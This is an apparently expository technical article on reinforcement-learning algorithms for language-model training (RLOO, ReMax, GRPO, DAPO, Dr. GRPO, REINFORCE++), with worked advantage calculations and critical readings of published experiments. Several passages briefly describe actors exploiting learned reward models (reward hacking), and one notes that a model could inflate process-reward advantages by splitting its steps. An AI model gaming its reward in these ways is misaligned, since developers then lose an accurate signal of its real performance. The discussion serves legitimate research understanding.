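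Ahmadian and colleagues dropped the importance ratio and clipping, even though they took two gradient steps per batch and the actor had changed by the second step. Their PPO tests suggested this was safe. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved the reward. They also tested λ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 in GAE. Higher values did better, so relying less on the critic's predictions helped.

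"Back to Basics", the RLOO paper, argues that the gradient isn't noisy enough to justify accepting the critic's bias, because the actor starts from a strong model. After the first token, the supervised Llama model gave about 60% of the probability to the most likely token and more than 90% to the top 16, so there were few likely choices at each step.

Lambert notes that RLOO can also use PPO's clipping. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) similarly multiplies each advantage by a clipped importance weight for the whole response. Its pipeline uses one program to generate responses and another to train on them.

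### One greedy response or several sampled ones

RLOO trains on every response it generates, while ReMax discards its greedy response after scoring it. The table shows what each method gets from 512 generated responses.

| Method | Different prompts | Responses used for training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 512 | 512 |
| ReMax | 256 | 256 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 256 | 512 |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 128 | 512 |

ReMax could also compare several sampled responses with the same greedy one. With four samples, it would discard only one response in five. In RLOO, larger groups give a better baseline but cover fewer prompts for the same number of responses. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) criticises the need for several responses per prompt and the noise that remains when the group is small.

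A rough calculation shows which baseline is less noisy. Let σ² be the variance of the scores for a prompt. RLOO's baseline, the average of the other k − 1 scores, adds σ² / (k − 1) to the mean squared advantage. ReMax's baseline, the greedy score, adds the square of its distance from the true average score. In the running example, the estimated variance is 3.33, so RLOO adds 3.33 with two responses, 1.11 with four and 0.83 with five. The greedy score is 1 point above the sample average, so it adds about 1. Here the greedy baseline is much better than RLOO with two responses, about as good as RLOO with four and slightly worse than RLOO with five.

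Experiments on image captioning fit this pattern. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, sampled five captions per image and compared the greedy baseline with the leave-one-out average. The average gave lower gradient variance and better captions with all four model types, and it was slightly faster because it needed no greedy caption. But when Luo replaced the greedy caption with a single sampled one, the main caption score fell from 122.7 to 122.1. The gains from averaging were also small, from 127.3 to 127.9 over five runs of one model type.

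### When the greedy baseline is a poor one

The greedy baseline works badly when the greedy response scores very differently from typical samples. Choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely response, though Li and colleagues describe the greedy score as the mode of the reward distribution. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. If A has many possible continuations, each with a probability of at most 0.2, and B has only one, the greedy response has a probability of at most 0.12, while the response starting with B has a probability of 0.4.

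With rewards of 0 or 1, the greedy baseline is also 0 or 1. If the actor solves a problem 60% of the time and the greedy answer is correct, correct samples get an advantage of 0 and wrong ones get −1, so the actor learns only from the 40% of samples that are wrong. A baseline of 0.6, the mean reward, would give correct samples +0.4 and wrong ones −0.6, so the actor would learn from every sample. Both baselines give the same gradient on average.

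Li and colleagues prove that ReMax's gradient is unbiased and that its variance is bounded. The bound doesn't show that the greedy baseline helps, because the same argument gives plain REINFORCE a bound at least as low. They also prove that training converges to a point where the average gradient is zero, but only for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible context and next token.

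Their result on variance reduction covers a prompt with only two possible responses, both with positive scores. The table shows the variance of the gradient for the better response's logit when the scores are 3 and 1.

| Probability of the better response | No baseline | Greedy score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.21 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

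The greedy baseline reduces the variance until the better response reaches a probability of 0.75. For scores r₁ and r₂, with r₁ the higher, the limit is:

```
0.5 + 0.5 · r₂ / (r₁ − r₂)
```

The formula in the main text of *ReMax* has r₁ in the numerator, which would put the limit at an impossible 1.25. The proof in its appendix has r₂ and agrees with the table. The average score also has a limit, which is 0.83 in this example. Li and colleagues suggest that extra noise late in training could help by slowing over-optimisation, but noise also slows useful learning.

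How the variance compares with that of plain REINFORCE depends on the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the last two columns unchanged but raises the variance without a baseline from 0.13 to 11.3 in the bottom row. With scores of 1 and −1 and equal probabilities, REINFORCE without a baseline has zero variance, and the greedy baseline adds some. The scores in Li and colleagues' experiments were often negative, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them.

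The baseline that minimizes variance is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared size of each response's gradient, as Li and colleagues and *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) show. In general, neither the greedy score nor the average score equals this baseline. If the weights are uncorrelated with the rewards, the weighted average equals the ordinary one, which helps explain why *Kernelized Advantage Estimation* (2026) calls the expected reward optimal only under an uncorrelatedness condition. In the bottom row of the table, the rare response has a much larger gradient than the common one, so the best baseline is 1.2, below the average of 2.8.

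Computing the exact weights would require a separate gradient for every response. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) avoids this by assuming that the gradients of different tokens are nearly orthogonal and similar in size. The squared size of a response's gradient is then proportional to its length, so longer responses count more towards the baseline.

### Win rates in the original experiments

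Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. On 805 prompts, GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the supervised model that training started from. ReMax won 81.4% of the time, PPO 78.3%, and DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, 68.3%. ReMax's 3.1-point lead over PPO is only about one and a half standard errors. Its answers were also longer than PPO's in all three examples the paper prints for this test, and the win rates aren't corrected for length.

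In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with a stronger reward model. Mistral's win rate on the AlpacaEval leaderboard rose from 92.78% to 94.78% with 20,000 prompts, but was 92.80% with 40,000. They attributed the decline to over-optimisation of the reward model. They reported the best of nine combinations of prompt source and dataset size, used one random seed, and didn't train a PPO model for comparison.

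Ahmadian and colleagues tested RLOO on Reddit summaries and on the same Anthropic conversations, with 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. GPT-4 compared the outputs with reference summaries or the responses people had preferred. The table gives the win rates in percent.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Conversations (Pythia) | Conversations (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
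| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Vanilla policy gradient is PPO with λ = 1 and without the importance ratio or clipping, so it still has a critic. REINFORCE did slightly better without one, even though its baseline was just the average of all past rewards, regardless of prompt. This is more direct evidence that the critic was unnecessary than RLOO's lead over PPO. RLOO with k = 4 sampled four responses per prompt at each step, so part of its lead may come from extra data.

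The PPO results were probably too low. On the Llama conversations, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient, which suggests PPO's training went wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO. A PPO model of similar size trained by Huang and colleagues won nearly 80% of its comparisons on Reddit summaries, though with a different judge.

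Ahmadian and colleagues note that RLOO needs one model fewer than PPO, but they didn't measure memory or time. They also didn't study over-optimisation of the reward model. RLOO is still used, sometimes for reasons these experiments didn't test. For example, *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports using it with 16 responses per prompt because GRPO collapsed when the reward depended on length.

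## How does GRPO compute its advantages and its loss?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and compares their scores, as RLOO does, so it needs no critic. It also uses PPO's importance ratio and clipping, which let it take several gradient steps on each batch. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model at DeepSeek.

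### The algorithm by stage

In simplified code, their algorithm looks like this:

```
for round in range(num_rounds):
    reference = copy(actor)

    for prompts in batches:

        # Stage 1: generation
        old_actor = copy(actor)
        responses = old_actor.generate(prompts, samples=G)

        # Stage 2: preparation
        scores     = reward_model(prompts, responses)
        advantages = (scores - scores.mean(over="group"))
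                     / scores.std(over="group")

        # Stage 3: training
        for update in range(num_updates):
            loss = grpo_loss(actor, old_actor, reference,
                             responses, advantages)
            actor.step(loss)

    reward_model.update(new_examples, old_examples)
```

The G responses to one prompt form a group. The loss uses only the old policy's log-probabilities, so implementations store those instead of a second copy of the actor. If the outer loop runs for only one round, it has no effect on the actor, and the reference policy is the model that training started from.

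The preparation stage computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. In the running example, the mean is 1. The squared distances from it are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which average 2.5, so the standard deviation is 1.581.

| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +2 | +1.265 |
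| 2 | 2 | +1 | +0.632 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.632 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −1.265 |

Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so all three tokens of response 1 get +1.265. PPO gave them 1.831, 1.422 and 0.960. Within this group, each GRPO advantage is 0.474 times the RLOO advantage, so the two methods push each response's probability in the same direction but with different strength. Some software computes the variance by dividing by G − 1 instead of G, which gives a standard deviation of 1.826 and makes every advantage 13% smaller.

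Adding 10 to all the scores, or multiplying them all by 10, leaves the advantages unchanged. Shao and colleagues argue that relative scores suit reward models, which usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. This argument supports subtracting the mean more than it supports dividing by the standard deviation. In a reward model like InstructGPT's, a score gap of 4 predicts a much stronger preference than a gap of 0.4, and the division discards that information.

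If all the responses in a group have the same score, the standard deviation is 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. The usual solution is to add a small constant to the standard deviation, as *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) does. Every advantage is then 0, and the group contributes only its KL penalty to the gradient.

### The loss

For a token t in a response with advantage A, the loss uses PPO's clipped term and the k3 estimate of the KL divergence:

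```
objective_t = min( ratio_t · A ,
                   clip(ratio_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )
              − β · k3_t

loss = − mean over responses( mean over tokens( objective_t ) )
```

The software averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses. Each response therefore has the same total weight before its advantage is applied, so a token in a long response counts for less than one in a short response. In the running example, each token of response 1 has a weight of 1.265 / (3 × 4) = 0.105. If response 2 were 30 tokens long, each of its tokens would have a weight of 0.632 / (30 × 4) = 0.005.

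At the first update, every ratio is 1. The advantages in a group add up to 0, so the clipped terms average to 0 and the loss equals β times the estimated KL divergence. A loss close to zero is therefore normal in GRPO and doesn't mean the actor has stopped learning. The gradient isn't zero, because each advantage multiplies the gradient of a different response's log-probability.

Shao and colleagues also derive this first gradient. Each token's log-probability gradient is multiplied by:

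```
A + β · (π_ref,t / π_t − 1)
```

With β = 0.04, the value they used, the tokens of response 1 get these multipliers:

| Token | Log-probability difference | Advantage | KL correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.265 | −0.007 | 1.258 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 1.265 | +0.004 | 1.269 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.265 | −0.013 | 1.252 |

The correction lowers the multiplier for tokens that the actor favours more than the reference policy does. It is tiny here, but it grows quickly when the actor gives a token a much lower probability than the reference policy does. If π_t were a hundredth of π_ref,t, the correction would be +3.96.

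Shao and colleagues put the penalty in the loss to keep the advantage calculation simple. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that PPO's per-token penalties usually sum to a larger total over a longer response, which may discourage the actor from writing more. For example, with β = 0.1 and an average log-probability difference of 0.05, the penalties total 0.5 over 100 tokens and 5 over 1,000. GRPO averages the penalty over the response's tokens, so it doesn't grow with length.

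### Why no critic loss remains

GRPO uses the mean of the group's scores as its baseline, instead of the values PPO gets from a critic. A mean has no weights to train, and as Lambert notes, removing the critic also removes its loss.

The mean also needs no training as the actor changes, because GRPO estimates the expected reward from the sampled responses, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains. Shao and colleagues dropped the critic because it is usually about as large as the actor, and because accurate values for every token are hard to learn when only the last token gets a score.

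HybridFlow's table of functions nevertheless mentions critic losses for GRPO and ReMax, probably because the table describes a general interface. The function `update_critic` takes an algorithm's name as an argument and selects the matching loss, so one description covers every algorithm the software supports. The table does not mean that ReMax needs a critic, since the ReMax program printed in HybridFlow has no critic code. A GRPO program can leave out the same code.

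### Scoring each reasoning step

A single score for a long solution doesn't show where the solution went wrong, so Shao and colleagues tested two versions of GRPO. Outcome supervision, described above, uses one score per response. In process supervision, a process reward model scores the end of every reasoning step.

The software pools all the step scores in the group and normalises them with their mean and standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later step in the same response. The table shows a hypothetical group of two responses with two steps each. The four scores have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.328.

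| Response | Step | Score | Normalised score | Advantage of the step's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | +0.762 | +0.915 |
| A | 2 | 0.7 | +0.152 | +0.152 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | +0.762 | −0.915 |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | −1.677 | −1.677 |

The two opening steps have the same score but opposite advantages, because B's opening led to a bad second step. If both responses began with the same text and were equally long, the effects of these advantages on that text would cancel at the first update. The actor would then learn only from the second steps, where the responses differ.

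The sum also depends on the number of steps. Ten steps that each score half a standard deviation above the mean give the first step an advantage of 5, while two such steps give it an advantage of 1. An actor could therefore increase its advantages by splitting a good solution into more steps.

In experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO with process supervision did better than GRPO with outcome supervision on two mathematics benchmarks. Both did better than online rejection sampling, which trains the actor equally on all its correct responses and ignores the wrong ones. Shao and colleagues attribute GRPO's better results to its graded rewards and penalties. The comparison can't separate the effect of grading from the effect of penalties, and GRPO also used a learned reward model, whereas rejection sampling checked the final answer.

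### Renewing the reward model and the reference policy

As the actor improves, its responses become less like the ones the reward model was trained on, and the scores may become less reliable. Iterative GRPO therefore updates the reward model after each round, in the algorithm's outer loop. The developer builds new training examples from the actor's latest responses and continues training the reward model on a mix of these and data from earlier rounds, which makes up 10% of the total. The latest actor then becomes the reference policy for the next round.

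Resetting the reference policy brings the KL penalty back to zero, so the penalty limits how far the actor moves within a round, but not how far it moves from the original model over several rounds.

Safe-RLHF also updated its scoring models between rounds, but it needed crowdworkers to label the new responses. Shao and colleagues labeled responses for their reward model by checking the final answer, which a program can do for any number of new responses. They ran two rounds with the 7-billion-parameter model, and its performance improved significantly, mostly in the first round.

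### The DeepSeekMath experiment

The main experiment began with DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, which had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. The RL data consisted of about 144,000 questions from the fine-tuning set, all related to the benchmarks GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems). For each question, the actor sampled 64 responses of up to 1,024 tokens. The learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁶ and the KL coefficient was 0.04.

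The actor made only one update after each generation stage, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. The experiment therefore tested the group-based advantages and the KL term, but not GRPO's clipping.

| Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

The Chinese scores improved even though the RL questions were in English, so the actor had learned more than the style of the training questions. In early 2024, a score of 51.7% on MATH was close to GPT-4's 52.9%. A year later, DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a subset of the same benchmark.

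To see what the training had changed, Shao and colleagues sampled K responses per question and measured how often the most common answer was correct (Maj@K) and how often at least one answer was correct (Pass@K). GRPO raised Maj@K but not Pass@K. They concluded that it had made correct answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve new kinds of problems. They suspected that their setup was partly responsible, because it reused questions from supervised fine-tuning and used a simple sampling method.

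### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

DeepSeek later used GRPO for its general-purpose models. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, so a critic of the same size would have added another 671 billion to train.

The RL prompts for V3 covered mathematics, code, writing, role-play and question answering, and the source of the reward depended on the task. For code and mathematics with a definite answer, programs checked the responses. When a question had a reference answer but responses could word it in many ways, a reward model judged whether the response matched. For creative writing and other tasks without a reference answer, the reward model scored the response directly. DeepSeek trained this model on preferences together with the reasoning behind them, to make it harder to exploit. For open-ended questions, DeepSeek also used V3's own judgments, combined by voting.

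For R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO to V3's base model without first doing supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a much simpler reward, the equally weighted sum of an accuracy score and a format score. The format score rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between designated tags.

DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, not even the process reward models that had worked well in DeepSeekMath. It had found that actors learned to exploit such models during large-scale RL, and retraining the reward models would have taken more computation and complicated the pipeline.

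With these rewards, the advantages depend mainly on how many responses in the group are correct. If all 16 responses to a question follow the format, correct ones score 2 and wrong ones score 1. The format point they share cancels when the software subtracts the mean.

| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
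| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A correct response gets the largest advantage when few others in its group are correct. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* notes that, without the standard deviation and clipping, the part of the loss for correct responses has the same form as supervised fine-tuning, with the model's own correct responses as the examples. The part for wrong responses trains the model to make them less likely.

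R1-Zero's settings differed from DeepSeekMath's in several ways:

| Setting | DeepSeekMath | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per question | 64 | 16 |
| Maximum response length (tokens) | 1,024 | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| KL coefficient | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Updates per generation stage | 1 | 16 |

Each generation stage produced 8,192 responses, which the software split into 16 minibatches of 512 and used once. By the last minibatch, the actor had been updated 15 times since the old policy generated the responses, so the importance ratio now mattered. Every 400 updates, or 25 generation stages, the latest actor replaced the reference policy, as in iterative GRPO, but there was no reward model to update.

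R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates, and its responses grew much longer.

### A different ratio and a very loose limit

The GRPO formula in the DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 papers differs slightly from the one in DeepSeekMath. It uses one ratio for the whole response, the product of the token ratios, instead of a separate ratio for each token. It also applies k3 to the probability of the whole response.

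For the first RL stage of R1, DeepSeek set the clipping limit ε to 10, whereas InstructGPT used 0.2. The clipping range for the ratio is therefore −9 to 11. The ratio can't be negative, so the lower limit never takes effect, and clipping removes a gradient only when the advantage is positive and the ratio exceeds 11. DeepSeek reports that lower values of ε removed the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values could make training unstable.

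How loose this limit is depends on whether the code used token ratios or whole-response ratios. With token ratios, a token with a starting probability above about 0.09 could never reach the limit. With whole-response ratios, a 10,000-token response would reach it if the average log-probability of its tokens rose by only 0.00024. The formula supports whole-response ratios, but DeepSeek's comment about the gradients of tokens fits token ratios. The k3 term also favours token ratios, because k3 can become enormous when computed from the probability of a long response.

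### Rewards for the finished R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3's base model on thousands of readable examples and then alternated between RL and supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) divides the process into four stages:

| Stage | Training | Source of the examples or rewards |
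|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervised fine-tuning | Readable chains of thought |
| 2 | GRPO | Accuracy, format and language consistency |
| 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | About 800,000 examples, including the model's best responses |
| 4 | GRPO | The same rules for reasoning, and reward models for general prompts |

The language-consistency reward is the proportion of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. It slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result.

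The second GRPO stage used two reward models. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer and was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, each judged four times by DeepSeek-V3 instead of human labelers. The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and it scored the chain of thought as well as the answer. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines recommend against showing automated graders the chain of thought.

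DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of this stage's 1,700 updates, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. The survey suggests that using them was feasible only because the earlier stages had already established the model's reasoning. Testing that explanation would require a run with the stages in a different order.

The second GRPO stage mostly improved general conversation. R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, but only from 78.1% to 79.8% on AIME. Both conversation benchmarks use a language model as the judge. DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to collect the judgments for its helpfulness reward model, so part of the gain on that benchmark may come from the similarity between the training reward and the test.

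## Which parts of GRPO have been changed since, and why?

Researchers who tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results with plain GRPO often fell short. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, scored only 30% on AIME 2024 after they trained it with GRPO, whereas DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same model. They then changed all three stages of the loop and reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. The table lists their changes in the order added, so each score includes all the changes above it.

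| Change | Stage | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | | 30% |
| Leave cut-off responses out of the loss | Training | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | Training | 38% |
| Penalise very long responses | Preparation | 41% |
| Average the loss over all tokens | Training | 42% |
| Replace groups whose responses are all right or all wrong | Generation | 50% |

Each score averages 32 attempts at each of 30 questions, but each configuration has only one score, and the gain from a change may depend on which changes came before it. Yu and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty, because a model that learns long reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway.

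### Generation: replacing uniform groups

Without a KL penalty, a group whose responses are all correct or all wrong contributes nothing to the gradient, because its advantages are 0. The problem grows as the actor improves. With groups of 16, if the actor solves a question 95% of the time, all 16 responses are correct 44% of the time. If the actor solved every question in a batch of 512 at that rate, only about 287 would contribute to the update, and the gradient would be noisier.

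DAPO's dynamic sampling discards these groups and draws new prompts until the batch is full. In the example, that takes about 910 prompts instead of 512. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns about this extra computation. Yu and colleagues argue that additional prompts add little time because the longest responses usually determine how long generation takes. They also report that their training converged sooner because it needed fewer steps. Their argument about generation time depends on the GPUs having spare capacity while the longest responses finish. Comparisons by training step, including the one with DeepSeek, also leave out the computation used to generate the discarded responses.

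### Preparation: dividing by the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation biases training towards very easy and very hard questions. Their version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves it out:

```
GRPO:       A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation
Dr. GRPO:   A =  score − group mean
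```

The advantages in the running example become +2, +1, −1 and −2, which are RLOO's advantages multiplied by 3/4.

With scores of 0 and 1, the effect of the division is easy to calculate. If a fraction p of the group is correct, the standard deviation σ is √(p(1 − p)). Before clipping and any adjustment for length, the group's contribution to the gradient is:

```
GRPO:       σ  · (mean gradient of correct responses
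                  − mean gradient of wrong responses)
Dr. GRPO:   σ² · (the same difference)
```

Here "gradient" means the gradient of a response's log-probability. For a group of eight, the multipliers are:

| Correct responses | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyses the methods in terms of this same standard deviation, and describes dynamic sampling as removing the groups in the last row. Under GRPO, an evenly split group still has the largest multiplier. Dividing by the standard deviation only raises a 7–1 group's multiplier from 44% of the evenly split group's to 66%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, claims that GRPO puts the most weight on nearly decided prompts and very little on evenly split ones. That is true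 of the largest single advantage, which belongs to the one response in a 7–1 group that differs from the other seven, but not of the group as a whole.

With large groups and no clipping, the division also makes the actor maximise 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. On that scale, improving from 98% to 99% or from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as improving from 50% to 51%. This weighting is a fault if the goal is the highest average accuracy, but a developer who wants progress on questions the actor rarely solves might prefer it. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) deliberately amplifies the advantages of difficult prompts.

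Removing the division also changes the overall size of the advantages. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the advantages shrink by a factor of nearly 3 for groups of eight, and by up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128, when one response in the group is correct. A learning rate tuned for GRPO may therefore not suit Dr. GRPO.

### Preparation: normalising over the batch

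Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, keep the division but calculate the standard deviation over the whole batch. They describe two versions. One samples a single response per prompt and subtracts the batch mean, so its baseline ignores how hard each prompt is. The other, for reasoning tasks, subtracts the group mean first:

```
A' = score − group mean
A  = (A' − batch mean of A') / batch standard deviation of A'
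```

Suppose the batch contains the running example and a second group whose scores are almost tied.

| Scores | GRPO advantages | Batch-normalised advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0, −1 | +1.26, +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 | +1.79, +0.89, −0.89, −1.79 |
| 1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.09, +0.09, −0.09, −0.09 |

GRPO gives full weight to small and possibly meaningless reward differences in a nearly tied group like the second. Hu and colleagues describe the advantages in such a group as exploding, but these advantages can't exceed √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four responses. Batch normalisation divides every advantage by the same number, so the relative weights of the groups are the same as in Dr. GRPO.

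In a test on general conversation, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with a learned reward model. On Chat-Arena-Hard, the single-response version scored 46.7, GRPO with four responses per prompt 46.8, ReMax 45.1 and RLOO 44.6. Sampling several responses therefore gave GRPO almost no advantage on this benchmark. The results on reasoning favour batch normalisation more clearly:

| Training and test | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
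|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, average | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math trained on MATH, tested on AIME 2024 | 18.96 | 21.04 |
| The same model on MATH-500 | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with Python tools, average of competition tests | 22.58 | 24.10 |

The version in the last row also replaced GRPO's k3 penalty with k2, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the normalisation. Hu and colleagues also trained models on only the 30 questions of AIME 2024. GRPO scored 95% on those questions but 0% on AIME 2025, while REINFORCE++ scored 71% and 2.5%. With 30 test questions, 2.5% is less than one correct answer. The gap was much larger when each model had 16 attempts per question, with GRPO at 0.4% and REINFORCE++ at 40%, but few developers would train on so little data.

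Hu and colleagues also cite three later projects that compared batch-level and group-level normalisation. LitePPO found the batch version more stable. DLER found that it stayed stable when responses were cut short, while accuracy with group normalisation declined. ScaleRL, whose experiments used 16,000 GPU-hours, found the batch version only slightly better in efficiency and final performance. These summaries come from Hu and colleagues, whose own method the results support, but the ScaleRL result is probably the best guide to the size of the benefit.

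### Preparation: responses that run too long

DAPO changes the treatment of responses that reach the length limit. Giving every cut-off response a low score, as earlier pipelines did, also punishes sound reasoning that merely ran out of space. Yu and colleagues first left cut-off responses out of the loss, which raised the AIME score by 6 points. They later added a gradual penalty to the score:

```
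up to 16,384 tokens:        0
16,384 to 20,480 tokens:    (16,384 − length) / 4,096
```

A response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point, and one that reaches the limit of 20,480 loses a full point. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so even a correct answer at the limit scores higher than any wrong answer.

### Training: how much each token counts

GRPO averages over each response's own tokens, so a token in a 100-token response weighs ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token response with the same advantage. Liu and colleagues point out that this favours shorter responses when the answer is correct, because each token is reinforced more strongly, and longer responses when it is wrong, because each token is penalised less.

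DAPO divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the group, and Dr. GRPO divides it by a constant, such as the maximum response length. The table shows the weight of one token, before multiplying by its advantage, in a group with one response of each length.

| Method | Divisor | 100-token response | 1,000-token response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 × the response's own length | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
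| DAPO | 1,100 tokens in the group | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Dr. GRPO | 2 × a constant of 3,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

DAPO still gives a token less weight when the other responses in its group are long. Dr. GRPO removes that dependence too. Under both methods, a 1,000-token response has ten times the total weight of a 100-token one, so long responses dominate the update.

Liu and colleagues found the same division by response length in five open-source implementations of PPO, including TRL and OpenRLHF, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

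Dr. GRPO was tested against GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from MATH. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO slowed the growth in length and made wrong responses much shorter, while accuracy stayed similar. In a larger run, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs. This shows that the recipe works, but not that the corrections were responsible, because there was no GRPO run for comparison.

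Liu and colleagues suggest that the bias may also explain part of the growth in R1-Zero's responses, which many people had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. Their own measurements give this limited support. The bias should have made wrong responses grow faster than correct ones, but both grew about eightfold. Wrong responses were 1.67 times as long as correct ones in DeepSeek's base model before RL, and 1.65 times as long in R1-Zero. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the questions R1-Zero still gets wrong are harder.

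Yu and colleagues changed the averaging for similar reasons. They had seen long responses fill up with gibberish and repetition that GRPO penalised too weakly. Their change added only one point on AIME, but they report more stable training and healthier growth in response length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) removed the length bias and repeated some experiments on learning from correct and from wrong responses, and the trends stayed the same. The formula does contain a length bias, but the evidence that it affects accuracy is weak.

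### Training: a higher upper limit

The remaining changes concern the importance ratio and clipping. Yu and colleagues noticed that the actor's entropy fell quickly with plain GRPO, until some groups consisted of nearly identical responses. They attributed this to the upper clipping limit, which restricts rare tokens much more than common ones, as it does in PPO. The tokens that hit this limit had an average probability below 0.2.

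DAPO therefore raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. Reducing the lower limit would let the optimiser push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero, reducing variety further. The small increase in the upper limit compounds over batches. If a token's probability rose exactly to the limit each time, going from 0.01 to above 0.5 would take 22 batches with a limit of 1.2 and 16 with 1.28. The entropy stopped collapsing, and the AIME score rose by 2 points.

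### Training: one ratio for each response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (*Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, 2025) found a more serious problem while training Qwen models at Alibaba. GRPO sometimes caused a collapse that they couldn't reverse, even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings. The risk was greatest with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their subnetworks (experts) for each token. In a 30-billion-parameter model, one update changed about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response, which made the token ratios fluctuate widely.

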